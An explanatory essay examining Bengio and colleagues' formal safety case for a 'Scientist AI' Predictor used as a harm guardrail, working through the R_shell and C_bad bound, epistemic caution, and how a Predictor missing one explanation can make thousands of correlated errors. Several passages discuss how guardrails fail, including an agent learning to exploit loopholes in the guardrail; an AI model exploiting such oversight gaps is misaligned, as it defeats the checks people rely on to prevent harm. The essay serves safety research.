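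Suppose that withholding carries a risk of 0.001 and α is 1, which allows the log-odds of harm to rise by up to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in the odds. With the exact risk of 0.081, the log-odds rise by 4.5 and the guardrail withholds the answer. Without theory C, the estimated risk is 0.0013, so the log-odds rise by 0.29 and the guardrail releases the answer.

A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind this guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a second limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. This limit applies to the whole deployment, and the odds come from the exact posterior. The definition depends only on the outcome, so an unintended error can make a Predictor dangerous just as a hidden goal can.

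### Safety in the limit

The simplest guarantee is for a Predictor that converges to the posterior. Its guardrail eventually makes the same decisions as one that uses exact probabilities, so the system is safe if the exact guardrail is safe.

That condition does not follow from the rule for single answers, because small increases in risk can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases added, the total would be 10. This would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and turn a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume this condition for each harmful event and each kind of deployment.

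The limit result gives no guarantee for a training run that stops early. It also gives no convergence rate, so a developer who knows that J equals 0.01 cannot work out how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior. The October 2026 bound by Hu and colleagues relates J to this distance for flow networks, but only through a coverage ratio that users cannot calculate.

### Epistemic caution

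The second guarantee limits confident mistakes. At a caution level ρ, a Predictor violates epistemic caution on a query if

- its probability is below ρ/2 but the posterior probability is above ρ, or
- its probability is above 1 − ρ/2 but the posterior probability is below 1 − ρ.

The guardrail that has lost theory C estimates a risk of 0.0013 when the posterior risk is 0.081. Whether this is a violation depends on the level:

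| Caution level ρ | Is 0.0013 below ρ/2? | Is 0.081 above ρ? | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes (0.05) | No | No |
| 0.05 | Yes (0.025) | Yes | Yes |

The mistake is the same in both rows, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 permits the action either way. A caution level of 0.1 is too coarse for this threshold because it allows a posterior risk of up to 0.1. Setting ρ to 0.01 and permitting only actions with an estimated risk below 0.005 keeps the posterior risk at or below 0.01 on every query without a violation.

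Bengio and colleagues prove that violations become vanishingly rare as training continues. They assume that the share of typical deployment queries on which the Predictor's probability differs from the posterior by more than δ shrinks to zero, and that δ also shrinks. In any violation, this difference is more than ρ/2, so once δ is below ρ/2, the share of violations must shrink to zero too.

The convergence comes entirely from the assumption. The proof restates that assumption in a form that suits a guardrail, but it gives no reason to expect training to find theory C.

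Violations can also be vanishingly rare and still occur on the queries that matter most. Suppose only one deployment query in ten million concerns an action that only C predicts to be harmful. A Predictor could be wrong on every such query and still have a violation rate of one in ten million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries.

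Those queries would become more common if an agent learned to find loopholes in the guardrail. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he would train the agent and the guardrail as one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit questions the guardrail is uncertain about. This would not help with C, because a guardrail that has lost C can be wrong without being uncertain.

### A bound for every training step

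The main result, Theorem 5.26, does not assume convergence. It divides all possible Predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same value of J, and uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band when the networks are randomly initialized.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share within a band.

At any training step, the chance that the Predictor is dangerous is a sum over the bands:

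chance of danger = Σ (chance of being in the band) × (dangerous share of the band after training)

By the definition of C_bad, the dangerous share of a band after training is at most C_bad times its share at initialization. By the definition of R_shell, the share at initialization is at most R_shell. Every term in the sum is therefore at most the chance of being in the band times C_bad × R_shell. The chances of being in the various bands add up to 1, which leaves

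chance of danger ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here is an invented case with two bands:

| Loss band | Random networks in the band | Dangerous share of these | Trained networks in the band | Dangerous share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Low loss | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 5 in 1,000 |

R_shell is 1 in 1,000 and C_bad is 5, so the bound is 0.5%. The actual chance that a trained network is dangerous is just below that, compared with about two in a million for a random network. Most of the increase occurs because training moves networks into the low-loss band, and a smaller part comes from the fivefold rise within that band.

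As Bengio and colleagues say, the proof is simple algebra, so the case for safety depends on the sizes of the two quantities. They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in the training signal marks a Predictor as dangerous. Training could still concentrate on dangerous Predictors by accident if danger were correlated with something that affects training, such as gradient size. For example, if one in a million networks in a band were dangerous, but half of those with a certain gradient pattern were, training that favoured the pattern could raise the dangerous share up to 500,000-fold.

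The bound applies to each training step separately. If developers save 100 versions during a run and choose one of them, the chance that the chosen version is dangerous could in principle be 100 times the bound for a single step.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

To show why R_shell should be small, Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe harm to many users who were healthy at first. With 100 users and 100 critical replies to each, the guardrail has to make 10,000 mistakes, all in the dangerous direction. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any particular mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is

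0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

According to the 2026 safety argument, the 1% is only an illustration and the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of Predictors that show the whole pattern, whatever produces it.

The paper does not work out what happens when the mistakes share a cause, but the calculation is easy. Suppose that theory C describes how months of flattery make people psychologically dependent, and that every single reply looks harmless to a Predictor that neglects C. If 1% of the Predictors in a band neglect C, the results are:

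| Cause of the mistakes | Share making any one mistake | Share making all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent causes | 1% | 10^−20,000 |
| Neglecting C causes each mistake with probability 0.999 | About 1% | About 1 in 2 million |
| Neglecting C causes every mistake | 1% | 1% |

The middle column is practically the same in every row, so we can infer almost nothing about the rate of the whole pattern from the error rate on single replies. In the last row R_shell is at least 0.01, so the theorem is still true but no longer gives much reassurance.

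Nobody has measured which row is closest to a real Predictor. The trained samplers in earlier sections often lost whole regions at once, which makes the lower rows more plausible than the first.

A Predictor that neglects C can do this damage without a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest but uncoordinated mistakes. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the exclusion as covering "one-off honest mistakes" in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Neglecting C is an honest mistake, but it coordinates 10,000 others. This makes the Predictor dangerous under the formal definition, so the theorem covers it. However, Bengio and colleagues give no reason to think that such Predictors are rare.

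Training may also make Predictors that neglect C more common. Consequence-invariant training does not select for harm, but it could favour these Predictors because simpler explanations are easier to find and already fit most of the data. In the chain of 100 states, on-policy training at first made the far end harder to reach, although nothing rewarded this. If 1% of the networks in a band neglected C at initialization and 50% did after training, C_bad would be 50 and the bound would be 0.5.

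### What might catch a missing explanation

Bengio and colleagues offer several safeguards against errors on safety questions. The first requires training to give a minimum share of its weight to questions about harm, so that neglecting C raises the loss.

The rise in average loss may be tiny. If the loss is forward KL, a risk estimate of 0.0013 instead of 0.081 adds 0.26 nats to the loss on one query. Suppose that questions about harm get 10% of the weight and that C matters for one in a million of them. The average loss then rises by about 0.000000026 nats. Giving a probability of 50.01% to every event with a posterior probability of 50% would raise the loss by about as much. The requirement sets a minimum for questions about harm as a group, not for the particular questions on which C matters.

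Even this small rise may not show up in a real training run, because the run has to estimate J from the explanations it has found.

The second safeguard is coherence. The Predictor has to assign probabilities to the statements in the Explainer's arguments, and the loss penalizes probabilities that contradict one another. This makes it harder to hide a false conclusion behind a plausible argument. But a Predictor that neglects C can still be perfectly coherent, because its probabilities of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B are what Bayes' rule would give if C had been ruled out in advance.

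A more useful rule here is that when a text makes a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for the text. If a psychologist has published theory C, the Predictor must then give C a probability when it explains why the psychologist wrote the article. But the rule applies only to queries that involve such a text, so the Predictor may still fail to use C when judging a chatbot's reply. The rule also doesn't help if nobody has published C.

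The remaining safeguards are safety margins and abstention. A margin wide enough to cover the 0.08 error caused by neglecting C would exceed the guardrail's threshold of 0.01, so the guardrail would block everything.

The system could instead use a larger margin only where its estimates are unreliable. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he has a method for training the Predictor to estimate its own uncertainty, though the mathematical guarantee does not depend on it. The paper leaves this kind of estimator to future work. Such an estimator would have to detect that an explanation might be missing, which cannot be inferred from a set of theories that all predict a low risk.

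### Rarity among random networks and among accurate ones

The idea that dangerous networks are rare predates the theorem. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialized network could do only by incredible luck, and that not much evil can come from such a network.

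The theorem needs something stronger because R_shell includes the share of networks in the low-loss bands that are dangerous, and training is supposed to end in those bands. The random networks there are by chance about as accurate as a trained Predictor, so they may also be about as capable of harm.

Dangerous networks can be rare among all random networks but common among the accurate ones. The chance of guessing 100,000 yes-or-no answers correctly is about 10^−30,103. If accurate networks are that rare at initialization, and dangerous networks make up a share of 10^−20,000, every accurate network could be dangerous. The chatbot example avoids this problem because its 1% refers to networks within a loss band, but the paper has no measurements for such a band.

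Its appendix gives a geometric argument instead. At a fixed loss, a Predictor can deviate from the posterior in very many directions, and only a few of them help a particular harmful plan. Suppose there are a million directions and 10,000 of them matter for the harm. If the deviation is equally likely to point in any direction, those 10,000 contain 1% of its squared length on average. By the paper's formula, the chance that they contain 5% or more is below 10^−8,900.

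This estimate depends on the loss rising equally fast in all directions. If the loss hardly rises in some direction, a Predictor can move far in that direction and stay in the same band. For example, if the loss is x² + y²/10,000, where y is an error that matters for harm, then at a loss of 1, x can be at most 1 in size but y can reach 100. If Predictors are spread evenly over a thin band around that loss, y is larger than 10 in size for 94% of them. With a loss of x² + y², y could never be much larger than 1 in size.

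Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can collapse when harmful deviations lie along flat directions that take up much of a band. Neglecting a rare explanation may well be such a direction. Under reverse KL, a sampler that omits a theory with 1% of the posterior probability has a loss of only 0.010 nats, no matter how many safety questions depend on it.

They also argue that random initialization can lead to cautious decisions. A network whose log-odds start near zero gives every event a probability near one half, far above the very low harm estimates that would allow a dangerous action. This advantage is unlikely to last in the low-loss bands, because most actions are harmless and an accurate Predictor has to give most of them a very low probability of harm.

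The argument also suits a guardrail with a fixed limit on risk better than the paper's guardrail, which is based on the change in log-odds. If a network puts the probability of harm at one half whether or not the chatbot sends a reply, the log-odds don't change, so the paper's guardrail would let every reply through. All 10,000 mistakes in the example would then come from one simple defect that is common among untrained networks. A fixed limit of 0.01 would block every reply.

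### Testing the assumptions

Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether R_shell is small by training many Predictors from different random starting points, sorting them by loss and searching each loss band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. They say certification needs either a structural argument or a reliable way to sample from a loss band.

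If none of 300 randomly chosen Predictors is dangerous, we can be 95% confident that the dangerous share is below 1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, we would need to test about three million Predictors and find none dangerous. No experiment could test enough Predictors to confirm a figure like 10^−20,000.

Trained networks are also the wrong sample for estimating R_shell, which concerns random networks that happen to have a low loss. Ordinary random initialization almost never produces such a network, so the paper suggests using methods from statistical physics to estimate how many networks have each level of loss. Tests on trained networks still have the advantage of measuring the chance of a dangerous Predictor directly, without needing R_shell or C_bad.

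Whoever runs such a test must also recognize a dangerous Predictor. Whether a Predictor is dangerous depends, by definition, on the harm that the exact posterior predicts, which nobody can compute. Testers who know theory C can check whether the Predictor accounts for it, but testers who have never thought of C would probably pass a Predictor that neglects it.

The first experiments will probably study something simpler. In April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he planned to train small models (fewer than about 10 billion parameters) from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models trained on the same data. He also planned to fine-tune larger existing models and measure whether they become less deceptive.

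Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but Bengio said it loses the mathematical guarantee. The theorem compares a trained Predictor with the distribution it started from. If that distribution consists of existing language models, which may already have absorbed human goals, there is little reason to expect R_shell to be small. Bengio also listed noise injected into training among the properties that help secure the guarantee, but according to the paper, the effect of noise on C_bad still needs theoretical and experimental study.

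In July, LawZero described the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee, and said the team was proposing experiments to test those assumptions. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no experiments on the Predictor or R_shell, but the list was incomplete and also left out the July paper. Be Giant's 10 November article, *How to keep AI in check?*, describes the system as one that researchers are building.

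Published criticism mostly concerns the wider Scientist AI programme and predates the theorem. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI and that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory and think it may arrive too late to matter.

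A comment on the forum page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* questions the line between predictors and agents. A network that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a player as soon as someone plays its top-rated move. The theorem partly avoids this objection because it defines danger by the harm that follows from using a Predictor, whether or not the Predictor is an agent. But it leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work, and Bengio now plans to build such agents by asking the Predictor which actions would achieve a user's goal. The guardrail would then have to judge actions chosen for their expected success, and an action whose harm only theory C predicts could rank among the best by that measure.
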